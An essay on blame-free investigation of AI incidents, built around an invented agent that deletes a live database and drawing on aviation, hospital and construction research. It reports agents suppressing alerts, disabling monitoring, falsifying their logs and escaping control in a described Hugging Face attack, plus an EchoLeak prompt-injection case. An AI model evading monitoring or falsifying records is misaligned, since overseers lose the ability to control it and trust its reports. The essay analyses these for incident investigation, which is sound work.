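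In data from more than 115 hospitals, death rates improved most where the deaths were spread across several surgeons' patients, according to CU Denver Business School (2015), where Desai worked. When the deaths were concentrated among a few surgeons' patients, more surgeons tended to leave. Only hospitals with more widely spread deaths tended to change their procedures as well. Fortune reports that hospitals with concentrated deaths saw no later reduction, even after the surgeons in question had gone. Both accounts support the direction of the effect, but neither gives the size of these differences, so they can't be used to estimate how much a hospital loses by blaming a few surgeons.

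Desai's explanation is that concentrated failures lead managers to blame fewer people or causes, "whether accurate or not", and to investigate less thoroughly. If hospitals with concentrated deaths simply had a few bad surgeons and little else to fix, their death rates should have fallen once those surgeons left.

Managers could easily be wrong, because deaths can cluster by chance. Suppose a hospital's ten surgeons perform equal numbers of equally risky operations, and six patients die. The chance that one of them operated on at least three of the six is about 16%. Among 115 such hospitals, about 18 would have a surgeon who seemed responsible for at least half of the deaths, and replacing that surgeon would not make patients safer.

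Chance also weakens the most encouraging example. At one hospital, half of the surgeons had lost at least one bypass patient in two years. The hospital introduced evidence-based protocols, staff training and committees drawn from several disciplines, and no bypass patient died the following year. If a hospital performs 100 operations a year and the risk of death in each is 2%, it will have a year without deaths 13% of the time, whatever its managers do:

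0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The comparison across all the hospitals is much stronger evidence than this one success, but it is still correlational. Hospitals with widely spread deaths may have differed in other ways, such as having more obvious faults in their procedures.

AHRQ PSNet's *Giving up learning from failures* summarises a study which found that heart surgeons stopped learning from their own failures after a certain point. A hospital that leaves the surgeon with the most patient deaths to fix the problem may therefore be relying on someone who has stopped improving.

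If the database company uses one agent for everything, all of the agent's failures will seem to have the same cause. Managers may be tempted to replace it, as hospitals replaced surgeons, without looking for other causes. But Desai did not study software, and a faulty model can cause many failures by itself. To check whether the agent is at fault, the company could also sort its failures by permission, type of task and size of the approval batch. If most of them happened in accounts with deletion rights, a new agent would probably have similar trouble.

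### How aviation protects people who report

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude must choose whether to report it, much like the colleague at the database company. The pilot may have broken a rule, and may be the only person who knows how it happened. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a voluntary programme to collect such reports. It decided that people would report more freely to an organisation other than the regulator, so the space agency NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives the reports.

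The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system protects people who report. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It then removes anything from the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA does not ask for the original reports, and with narrow exceptions it may not use them to punish anyone. The FAA states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

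The receipt is useful if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

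This immunity is narrow. NASA passes reports of accidents to accident investigators and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice, with the names still attached. The protection therefore applies mainly to near misses and minor violations, the events an organisation is least likely to discover without a report. The FAA says the programme depends on people reporting freely, but gives no figures on how many would stay silent without the protection.

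### How aviation protects investigations

After an accident, other rules separate the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. The main international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a civil aviation treaty. Under clause 3.1, quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), the "sole objective" of an investigation is prevention, and its purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability".

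The country where an aviation accident happened normally investigates it. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, that country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires proceedings to assign blame to be separate from the safety investigation, but Annex 13 doesn't forbid anyone to sue or prosecute.

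The U.S. Code also bars anyone from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies this ban to the report that contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. Courts can still admit the investigators' separate factual report.

A family suing an airline could therefore use the investigators' measurements of the wreckage, but not the board's conclusion that poor training caused the crash. The family would need its own expert to argue that point. This gives the airline less reason to fear the board's conclusions, while the people it harmed can still get the basic facts. The ban covers only civil suits for damages, so it does not protect a pilot or driver from criminal charges.

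### What AI laws require companies to report

The main AI laws rely on compulsory reports of serious harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents". California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". New York first planned to define these by high thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but according to Sidhu and colleagues the final law adopts California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says Illinois now has a similar law.

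| Rules | What companies or people report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after a developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only the deception |
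| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | Only the deception |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Any safety problem, voluntarily | 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Covered |

Of these AI laws, SB 53 comes closest to covering near misses. Its deception clause applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody is harmed. The clause doesn't apply if the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

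These definitions leave out some very serious events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was physically injured. OpenAI had opposed the law, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to make it stricter.

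The database company would probably not have to report its deletion under any of these laws, and certainly not the change that the colleague rejected. A duty to report every near miss could make matters worse, because regulators would receive 39 reports of near misses for each deletion, on the earlier figures, and companies would have a reason to define "near miss" as narrowly as they could. A voluntary system like NASA's avoids some of these problems, because people report what they think others should know. But it needs to offer something in return, and a company that would face no penalty for a near miss gains little from a promise of immunity.

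California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also differ in how they protect people who report problems. SB 53 protects some employees against retaliation. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The final text protects mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who noticed a problem might not qualify. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act.

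Whistleblower rules help employees expose an employer's misconduct. The colleague at the database company has no misconduct to expose, but wants to report that a dangerous change nearly got through, and to do so without harming the engineer's career or their own. NASA's system suits this colleague better because it hides the reporter's identity and the regulator waives the penalty for an honest mistake.

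### The cases against AI companies in 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Hindsight may have affected that judgement, since Bonta's office knew how the test had ended, but OpenAI's own timeline shows that staff had seen some of the agents' behaviour weeks earlier.

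The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also describes a joint demand from several states. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, and Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

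This pressure has already brought out information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests. It had publicly disclosed 27. The figure of more than 80 comes from OpenAI's opponent in court, and the two counts may define an incident differently. Even so, the public now knows of a gap that OpenAI had not announced. Other developers can learn little from the additional incidents until somebody describes them.

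Companies might write less because the state used OpenAI's own publications against it. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited two of them. In one, OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. In the other, its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers would benefit from knowing both. A cautious lawyer reading the complaint might advise the next company to keep such findings to itself, or to write that staff "could have" acted sooner rather than that they "should have".

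But OpenAI might not have been safer staying silent, because Bonta also accuses it of a lack of transparency. The state's case against the company therefore uses both what it published and what it left out. The effect on other companies will depend on which hurts OpenAI more.

California's penalties could be small or enormous. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be:

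53 × $2,500 × 2 = $265,000

That would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled people, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders changing how OpenAI works. These may matter more to the company than the penalties.

OpenAI's conduct so far is some evidence against the fear that companies will stop disclosing problems. It disclosed six more incidents in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Bonta's office announced its investigation that month and served a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI still published the finding about disabled monitoring in early October and the research on supervision a month later. But all of this came before the lawsuit, and OpenAI may have expected openness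 to help it avoid one. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI company has found.

No public evidence yet shows that AI companies have started putting less in writing. The lawsuit is less than three weeks old, and outsiders would struggle to notice the change. A company can't lawfully destroy records that it knows an investigation needs, but no such rule requires an engineer to put a doubt in writing. Staff may discuss the next alarming result in a meeting instead. The agents' logs would survive, but investigators would have no record of who knew about a warning and why they decided to continue, which is already the weakest part of OpenAI's account.

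Legal protection like that given to aviation accident reports would not have stopped California's suit. The American ban covers reports by an independent federal board and applies to suits for damages, whereas California is seeking penalties and court orders. OpenAI investigated its own decisions and published the results, which gives a court more reason to look at them. If the law protected such reports, a company could put embarrassing facts only in the protected report. The ban works in aviation partly because the company under investigation doesn't write the report, and because the factual record remains open to people suing the company.

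## Objections to investigating without blame

The database company could try to keep its staff talking by promising that its investigations won't blame anyone. But staff may also want accountability. In their interviews, Lupton and Sarwar found a tension between wanting to avoid blame and needing somebody to be accountable, and several objections to blame-free investigation start from that need.

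### Blame that moves to paperwork and machines

An organisation that forbids blame may only shift it from people to things. Sherratt (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of No Blame Ideology for Incident Investigation*, analysed 34 simulated incident interviews with construction safety experts. The interviewers were reluctant to explore people's actions and decisions, and concentrated instead on objects, paperwork and procedures, which they could fault without upsetting anyone. Sherratt calls this "New Blame". At its extreme, it produces explanations that resemble acts of God, with vague causes that nobody is responsible for or can learn from.

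Sherratt noticed the pattern by accident during a larger project on cognitive bias in interviews. The interviews were simulated, so they can't show how common the pattern is in real investigations. Some interviewers may also have avoided personal questions out of politeness, whatever they thought about blame.

Investigators could come to blame "the AI" in the same way as paperwork. This is an inference, since Sherratt studied construction, but an agent, like paperwork, is an attractive target because it can't take offence or lose its job. Unlike a form, the agent chose the destructive command, so investigators have good reason to examine it closely. A report would be more suspicious if it described the agent's behaviour at length but no decision by any person. For example, it might state that the agent had deletion rights without explaining who granted them or why that seemed reasonable.

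Sherratt's finding counts against investigations that avoid asking about people, but investigators can ask about people without punishing them. On Dekker's new view, they have to ask what people did and why it made sense to them. The company can leave the engineer's name out of its report, but if it also leaves out the approval, it won't learn what the approval screen showed.

### Whether people learn more when they feel responsible

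Removing blame might also remove a reason to improve. In *'My Bad!' How Internal Attribution and Ambiguity of Responsibility Affect Learning*, Myers, Staats and Gino (2014) argue that people put more effort into learning from a failure when they attribute it to themselves. People are less likely to do so when it is unclear who was responsible, and tend instead to attribute the failure to something outside their control. Myers and colleagues report that field and laboratory data support this account.

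An AI agent makes it less clear who is responsible for a failure. The engineer can say that the agent chose the command, and the administrator can say that the engineer approved it. If Myers and colleagues are right, both may learn less than they would have from a mistake that was clearly their own.

A reason for caution about this study is that a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that one of its authors, Francesca Gino, had committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson. Harvard later revoked her tenure. Gino denies the fraud allegations and wants a jury to decide the matter (Ethier, 2026, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*). None of this shows that anything is wrong with the 2014 study, but it makes independent evidence more valuable.

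Some of that evidence comes from an experiment in which people could blame a computer. Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, asked 64 German students to estimate quantities such as the height of houses and the weight of animals. After each estimate, the students saw how they had supposedly done compared with other people, but the researchers had set this feedback in advance. For half of the categories, the researchers warned students that the computer might have altered the feedback, and asked after each result whether the students thought it had.

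Mayer and colleagues modelled learning as a series of corrections to what a student expected:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (feedback − old expectation)

Suppose a student expects to beat 60% of other people and hears that they beat only 40%. With a learning rate of 0.3, the student's next expectation is 54%, and with a rate of 0.1 it is 58%. These rates are only illustrations, but students in the experiment did change their view of their own ability less when they thought the computer had interfered.

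*Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level* describes a similar result from a computer game. Players revised their estimates of skill more after outcomes they attributed to skill than after outcomes they attributed to outside causes, whether they were judging themselves or another player.

Both experiments measured what people believed about their ability, not whether they did better next time. Discounting a result is also sensible when something else caused it. If broad permissions were the main cause of the deletion, an engineer who concludes "I am careless" has learned the wrong lesson. In Mayer's experiment, students with lower self-esteem or more symptoms of depression learned in a more negative way, so a company that encourages self-blame may affect some staff much more than others.

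The better lesson from this research is to make responsibilities clear, ideally before anything goes wrong. A company can decide who is responsible for an agent's permissions without threatening to punish that person for an honest mistake.

Colleagues may be able to learn more from a mistake than the person who made it. *Learning from My Successes and Others' Failure* (2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures over ten years. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. Gino co-wrote this study too, so the same caution applies. If the result is right, the other engineers at the database company could learn more from the deletion than the engineer who approved it, provided they hear a frank account of it.

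### Answering for the method or for the result

The company also has to decide what its staff should answer for. People answer for their results under outcome accountability, and for how they reached a decision under process accountability. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on the difference. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) discusses these and later studies.

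Most of the experiments favour process accountability. People who had to explain their methods were less likely to stick with a failing choice just because they had already invested in it. They also searched for information more thoroughly, and their probability estimates were closer to how often the events happened. One proposed explanation is that people feel safe as long as they can defend their method, so stress interferes less with their thinking.

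This supports judging the engineer by how they reviewed the changes instead of by what the agent deleted. But Patil and colleagues point out that participants in the experiments usually didn't know which methods the evaluator would approve of, so they had to find reasons that would satisfy almost anyone. Employees often do know, because the company has a written procedure, and they can protect themselves by following it even if it is a bad one. If the database company required proof that the engineer had opened all forty-one changes, the engineer might open them all without reading any.

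Laboratory findings on accountability were mixed enough that a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis called for carefully controlled field trials. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a trial with more than a thousand volunteer forecasters. Over ten months, the volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test, on up to 137 questions. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither.

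Forecasters who were accountable for their work were more accurate than those who weren't. Those accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge in ways that helped others more. Those accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

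Judging people by results may not help the engineer as it helped the forecasters, because the forecasters had many results to learn from. On the earlier figures, only about one dangerous change reaches the engineer every twelve evenings. A reviewer who misses a quarter of such changes has a 75% chance of catching that one, and a reviewer who misses half has a 50% chance, so a single result is a poor way to tell them apart. The company could judge results more fairly by regularly adding harmless test changes to the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches.

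The way an organisation asks for an explanation may also matter. Patil and colleagues say a few words can turn a demand to "justify/defend your views" into a request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". The request sounds curious instead of accusing, though they acknowledge that researchers have not fully investigated how such wording affects decisions. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" lead people to think more self-critically. Punishing the engineer because the deletion happened is unlikely to have that effect.

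### What complaints about an AI can reveal

People can also use blame to communicate. Lupton and Sarwar contrast "swift blame", an immediate reaction with little attempt to understand what happened, with the philosopher Miranda Fricker's "communicative blame", which aims to make a wrongdoer see what was wrong and change. An organisation that suppresses both kinds loses what it could have learned from communicative blame.

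An AI system can't take such a message to heart. Killoran and Park argue that it lacks the moral understanding and capacity for repair that responsibility requires. But each of the three kinds of complaint in their scheme, mentioned earlier, could still point the database company to something worth checking:

| Kind of complaint | Example from Killoran and Park | What they think it signals | What the database company might check |
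|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "the system just did it" | The organisation has not explained the system well enough | Whether the approval screen shows what a command will do |
| Diminished control | "I was ignored" | The design has moved too much authority away from people | Whether the engineer could realistically reject a change |
| Condemnation | "it should never allow that to happen" | The system crossed a line that people consider unacceptable | Why an agent could delete customer records at all |

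Killoran and Park also link the categories to legal duties. Complaints of ignorance suggest failures in transparency and safeguards, for which a developer may be liable. Complaints about lost control suggest that an organisation relied too heavily on automation. Condemnation can involve several kinds of liability at once. The scheme can therefore help move attention from the machine to particular people's decisions.

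The scheme is still untested. It draws on earlier research into how people assign blame, including Killoran's doctoral thesis, but that research does not settle whether the blame points to the real cause. To test the scheme properly, researchers would take incidents whose causes investigators had already established, give other people only the complaints, and see whether they could identify the causes better using the scheme than using an ordinary checklist.

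The answer would depend on how much more often people make a complaint when it is justified. Suppose loss of control contributes to 30% of incidents, and people complain of it in 60% of those and in 50% of the others. After such a complaint, the chance that loss of control contributed is:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 34%

The complaint barely changes the estimate. If people made it in only 10% of the other incidents, the chance would rise to 72%, and the complaint would be useful evidence. No one has measured these rates for AI incidents.

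Some complaints will probably be misleading. People in Beckers' experiment blamed drivers even when they knew the drivers could hardly have avoided the crash, and people will probably condemn more strongly when the harm is greater, whatever caused it. Many people also never complain. In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the families alleged that the insurer knew its algorithm was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. If both figures are right, about 900 of every 1,000 denials would be wrong, and fewer than ten would be appealed.

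Complaints are therefore worth collecting as a place to start, but a lack of them is weak evidence that a system works.

### Just culture and the substitution test

An explanation that faults "the system" can be convenient for the people who run it. The database company's chief executive could announce that the deletion was a systemic failure, thank the engineer for being honest and change nothing else. In *Accountability and adapting to surprises*, Longstaff asks whether the person in charge of a failed system is at fault. She answers that blame is often appropriate when people ignored known dangers, but may not be when the problem was a real surprise or came from processes outside their control.

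Just-culture policies are meant to draw this line in advance. In Reason's version, the reviewer asks whether the person intended the harm, was impaired by drink or drugs, or knowingly broke a clear and workable rule. If the answers don't settle the matter, the reviewer applies the substitution test and asks whether a comparable peer would probably have done the same in the same situation. If so, punishing this person makes little sense, because their replacement would make the same mistake.

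These questions can be asked about managers as well as frontline staff. The company can ask whether other competent managers, knowing what its managers knew, would have given an agent deletion rights and left one engineer to handle forty-one approvals in an evening. At OpenAI, investigators could use the same test to ask whether a comparable responder who knew about the agents' message board on 27 June would have let the evaluation continue. But the test can excuse a bad practice if it is common. If most companies give agents their operators' permissions, a manager who does the same will pass.

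The substitution test is also open to hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows about the deletion has to imagine the judgement of someone who doesn't, and Fischhoff's third experiment found that people are poor at this. Hutchinson, in *Modifying an accident process and its justice system*, summarises a similar criticism of Reason's model, that people call a violation "reckless" only after it has led to a bad outcome. The model also requires investigators to reduce the accident to a chain of events before they judge anyone's part in it, which can leave out the circumstances that explain what the person did.

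The company could run the test instead of imagining it, by giving the same forty-one changes to other engineers without mentioning the deletion, but the result could still be hard to interpret. Suppose a quarter of them approve the deletion. One engineer in four may never read the changes, or every engineer may read them and miss one dangerous change in four. The engineer under review would be careless in the first case and unlucky in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to give each engineer several batches.

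A company can also have a just-culture policy and still treat people harshly. *Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms* (Heraghty, Rae and Dekker, 2020) examines how the people involved saw five accidents that their organisation had handled punitively. Its subtitle describes a policy that "gets done to you".

### Restorative practice

Dekker has proposed a restorative kind of just culture, in which people work out who was hurt, what they need and who has a duty to provide it, rather than which rule someone broke and what punishment fits. The people involved are accountable in the sense that they give an account of what happened, and they agree what each of them will do next. Hutchinson notes that this isn't necessarily gentle and that some outcomes can feel like punishment.

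In *Modifying an accident process and its justice system*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2021) introduced a blame-free accident investigation process at a joint venture between two construction companies. The new process dropped suspension and other punishments, and language that had made people feel they were on trial. Investigators collected several people's stories instead of looking for a single root cause, and workers helped to decide what should change.

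Heraghty and colleagues concluded that the restorative process can improve honesty, engagement and learning. According to Hutchinson, people were much more willing to tell their story honestly once they heard that nobody would be punished. Under the old process, they tended to avoid taking part. People who had seen colleagues treated badly in earlier investigations were still hard to involve, which suggests that a company can't undo a reputation for blame just by announcing a new policy.

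The trial was meant to last twelve months but ended in the eighth. One reason was that the client who had commissioned the work did not share the new approach, and its safety team was reluctant to give up the power to punish actions it considered reckless in hindsight. A company that depends on a large customer or a regulator may therefore be unable on its own to keep a promise not to punish.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one project, and the people who evaluated the process had helped design it. They reported benefits in how people took part in investigations, but did not report a fall in accidents.

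Restorative practice also gives the people who were harmed a part in the process, which an ordinary safety investigation may not do. In *Restorative justice and work‐related death*, Brookes looked for alternatives to the usual legal handling of deaths at work in Australia, where bereaved families often face long delays and get little information. TAC's *Restorative justice* describes a trial that a public accident insurer in the state of Victoria began in 2024 and has since ended. The insurer says clients were able to tell their stories and feel heard, though this is its own assessment.

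In a restorative meeting at the database company, customers who lost records would meet the engineer and the managers who set up the approval process. The agent could not usefully take part, so somebody from the supplier would have to answer questions about it. Managers would find it harder to blame "the system", because customers could ask them directly why one person had forty-one changes to approve. The meeting would not replace compensation or, where someone had broken the law, a prosecution.

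The legal, ethical and operational processes that follow a failure need not compete. *Organizational learning from construction fatalities*, a study based on its author's own experience in the field, found all three at work after a death on a construction project, and concluded that balanced attention to them helps an organisation learn. In practice, though, a frank apology to customers may become evidence in a lawsuit, and the legal protection that aviation gives to some accident reports does not cover such an apology.

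### Postmortems that change nothing

Software companies often use a simpler method, the blameless postmortem, a written review that looks for causes without assigning fault to individuals. After an outage, the people involved use logs and memory to build a timeline of what they saw, expected and did. They meet to discuss why each step seemed reasonable and what limited the damage. The document lists repairs, ideally with an owner and a deadline for each, and the company usually shares it with other teams. An engineer who has been promised no punishment might write that they approved forty-one changes in a minute because no change in the previous month had caused trouble.

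A common complaint is that little changes after an investigation. Edmondson has spent 20 years studying organisations that included hospitals, telecommunications firms and NASA's space shuttle programme, and writes in *Strategies for Learning from Failure* that she repeatedly saw efforts to learn from failure lead to no real change. The managers sincerely wanted to learn, and some teams spent many hours on postmortems and similar reviews.

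Edmondson's observation does not compare blameless reviews with others, so it does not show that blamelessness is the problem. A promise not to punish anyone removes one reason for hiding information, but it doesn't provide the money or staff for repairs. A shortage of either may also be why hospital investigators recommend so few strong remedies.

A company that doesn't blame people for a mistake can still insist that the repairs get done. Suppose an administrator is assigned in the postmortem to remove the agent's deletion rights by Friday, and the agent still has them a month later. The administrator's manager can ask why without breaking the promise not to blame the engineer. The administrator may have forgotten, or another manager may have told them to work on something else.

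## A procedure for investigating AI incidents

A promise not to punish honest mistakes makes people more willing to talk, but the database company still has to find out what happened and decide what to change. It could do this in nine steps. The sequence as a whole is a proposal that nobody has tested, and the support for each step varies:

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the records | Borrowed from aviation and other high-risk industries |
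| 2. Separate the inquiry from discipline | Borrowed from aviation, with one trial in construction |
| 3. Rebuild what the engineer and the agent each had before them | Borrowed from accident investigation |
| 4. Have some reviewers judge the approval without knowing the outcome | Experimental evidence of the bias, but only reasoning for the remedy |
| 5. Look for causes in the model, the context and the organisation | Borrowed from accident investigation and adapted to AI by reasoning |
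| 6. Replay the agent | Experimental, on test tasks |
| 7. Write findings that explain "user error" or "the AI decided" | Experimental, from one study of construction staff |
| 8. Rank remedies by strength | Borrowed from hospitals, where evidence for the ranking is thin |
| 9. Check later whether the remedies worked | Reasoned |

In this invented case, a manager had told the agent to "remove anything left over from the migration". The live customer database still had "migration" in its name, so the agent included it in its deletion plan. The engineer approved the plan as one of the evening's forty-one changes, and the agent carried it out.

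### Step 1: preserve the records

The company should stop the agent at once, but copy the records before repairing anything, because repairs can overwrite them. It needs to keep:

- the agent's full log, including its instructions, the files it read, the reasoning it wrote before acting, its commands and their results
- the exact versions and settings of the model and its scaffolding
- the agent's permissions that evening, and any record of who granted them
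- the approval screen as the engineer saw it, with the time of each approval
- the approval rules, the staffing rota and any warnings that people wrote before the deletion

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping most of the technical records. Sidhu and colleagues add records of the organisation, such as its oversight structure, the risks it had accepted and how staff could escalate a concern.

Some of these records may soon be deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. The company should therefore ask its supplier within days to keep the relevant data. If the agent read an outside web page, the agent's copy may be the only one left, because the page's owner could have changed or removed the original.

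The company should also save the database's own log, which the agent could not edit. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their records, so an agent's account of its actions needs checking against another source.

### Step 2: separate the inquiry from discipline

The people who investigate the deletion should not decide whether to punish anyone. Before the first interview, the company should tell the engineer in writing what the investigators may pass on, such as evidence of sabotage, or of recklessness as defined in the company's just-culture policy. If managers open a disciplinary case, they should gather their own evidence instead of using the interview.

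Aviation keeps the two processes apart in a similar way. But a company can't promise its staff protection from the courts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, warns that fear of liability leads companies to suppress investigators' findings, and points to evidence of this from cyber insurance. It calls for governments to change liability and disclosure rules so that companies have less reason to suppress them.

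Until then, the company could record the facts of the deletion in one document and its analysis in another. A court could still demand either document, but engineers could share the facts with colleagues and the supplier without waiting for lawyers to review every opinion about fault.

### Step 3: rebuild what each of them had before them

The investigators should ask the engineer for an account of the evening before showing them the reconstructed timeline, because seeing it could change what the engineer remembers expecting.

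For the agent, they should use the reasoning it wrote before it acted. They can then put the two positions side by side:

| | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Approve or reject forty-one changes in one evening | "Remove anything left over from the migration" |
| Information about the target | A one-line summary, "remove migration leftovers" | A database with "migration" in its name |
| Missing information | The database's name, which was on a second screen | A list of the databases still in use |
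| Safeguard they relied on | Permissions, which the engineer thought ruled out deleting live data | Review, since the agent's reasoning mentioned that an engineer would check the plan |

Investigators could easily miss the last row in a single timeline of events. It suggests that adding a warning for the engineer would solve only part of the problem, since the agent proposed the deletion partly because it expected somebody to check it. This is still a hypothesis, but investigators could test it by replaying the task without the mention of review.

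### Step 4: judge the approval without the outcome

This step guards against outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, also found this bias in its version of the bypass case.

Suppose the company sends records of twelve approvals to each of five engineers in another office. One approval led to the deletion, and the other eleven ended well. Each record ends at the moment of approval. Some of the eleven also involve deleting data, so that the one under investigation doesn't stand out. For each approval, the engineers write down what they would have expected to happen, what they would have checked and whether the approval met the company's standard. They learn the outcomes only after handing in their answers.

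Three of the five reviewers fault the engineer's approval, which led to the deletion. The five reviewers also find fault in 22 of their 55 judgements (40%) of the eleven other approvals. If the engineer's approval were no worse than the rest, at least three of five reviewers would still fault it about 32% of the time. The review gives little reason to think that the engineer was unusually careless, and good reason to think that approvals at this company often fall short of its own standard. If the reviewers had judged only the engineer's approval, the company would have learned only that most of them faulted it.

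Researchers already use similar arrangements to evaluate AI systems. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, two AI reviewers separately read records in time order with the assistants' identities hidden. Software adds the outcomes only after the reviews are final. However, the records include the assistants' messages, which may describe results, so the reviewers can still learn some outcomes early. The database company can avoid this problem by ending each file at the approval.

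Knowledge of the outcome can also influence the final report. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which evaluates medical AI systems, judges each decision by what was known at the time. A separate check uses later evidence to flag decisions that relied on information not yet available, but does not score the quality of care. The company could similarly ask one person to mark every criticism in its draft report that depends on something nobody knew that evening.

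Blind review suits only part of the investigation, because the people looking for causes need to know what happened. It may also fail if reviewers have heard about the deletion and recognise the file. Nobody has yet shown that blind review leads to better incident investigations.

### Step 5: look in the model, the context and the organisation

Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed framework for finding the causes of an agent's failure, which they sort into three categories. System factors are weaknesses in how the agent was built, and they stay the same wherever it works. Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

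The table applies these categories to the deletion and adds a row for the organisation:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Most useful records | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding | System documentation, change logs, system prompt and scaffolding logs | The scaffolding reduced the plan to one line for the engineer |
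| Contextual factors | Task definition, tools and information | User instructions, material the agent read, permissions and tool errors | A vague instruction, a misleading name and broad deletion rights |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and carrying out actions | The agent's reasoning, responses and actions | The agent took a live database for leftover data |
| Organisational decisions | How managers deployed, supervised and limited the system | Approval rules, staffing records, risk registers and earlier warnings | Nobody had checked whether one engineer could review forty-one changes |

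Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the harm, but they have causes of their own in the other categories. An investigator who finds that the agent misunderstood the database's name should therefore also ask why the name misled it and why it had no list of live databases. Ezell and colleagues accept that some causes fit two categories, because each category may suggest a different repair.

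Ezell and colleagues' example, EchoLeak, shows why investigators need access to records. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, the researchers could suggest a cause in each category, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Training the model to spot such instructions would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

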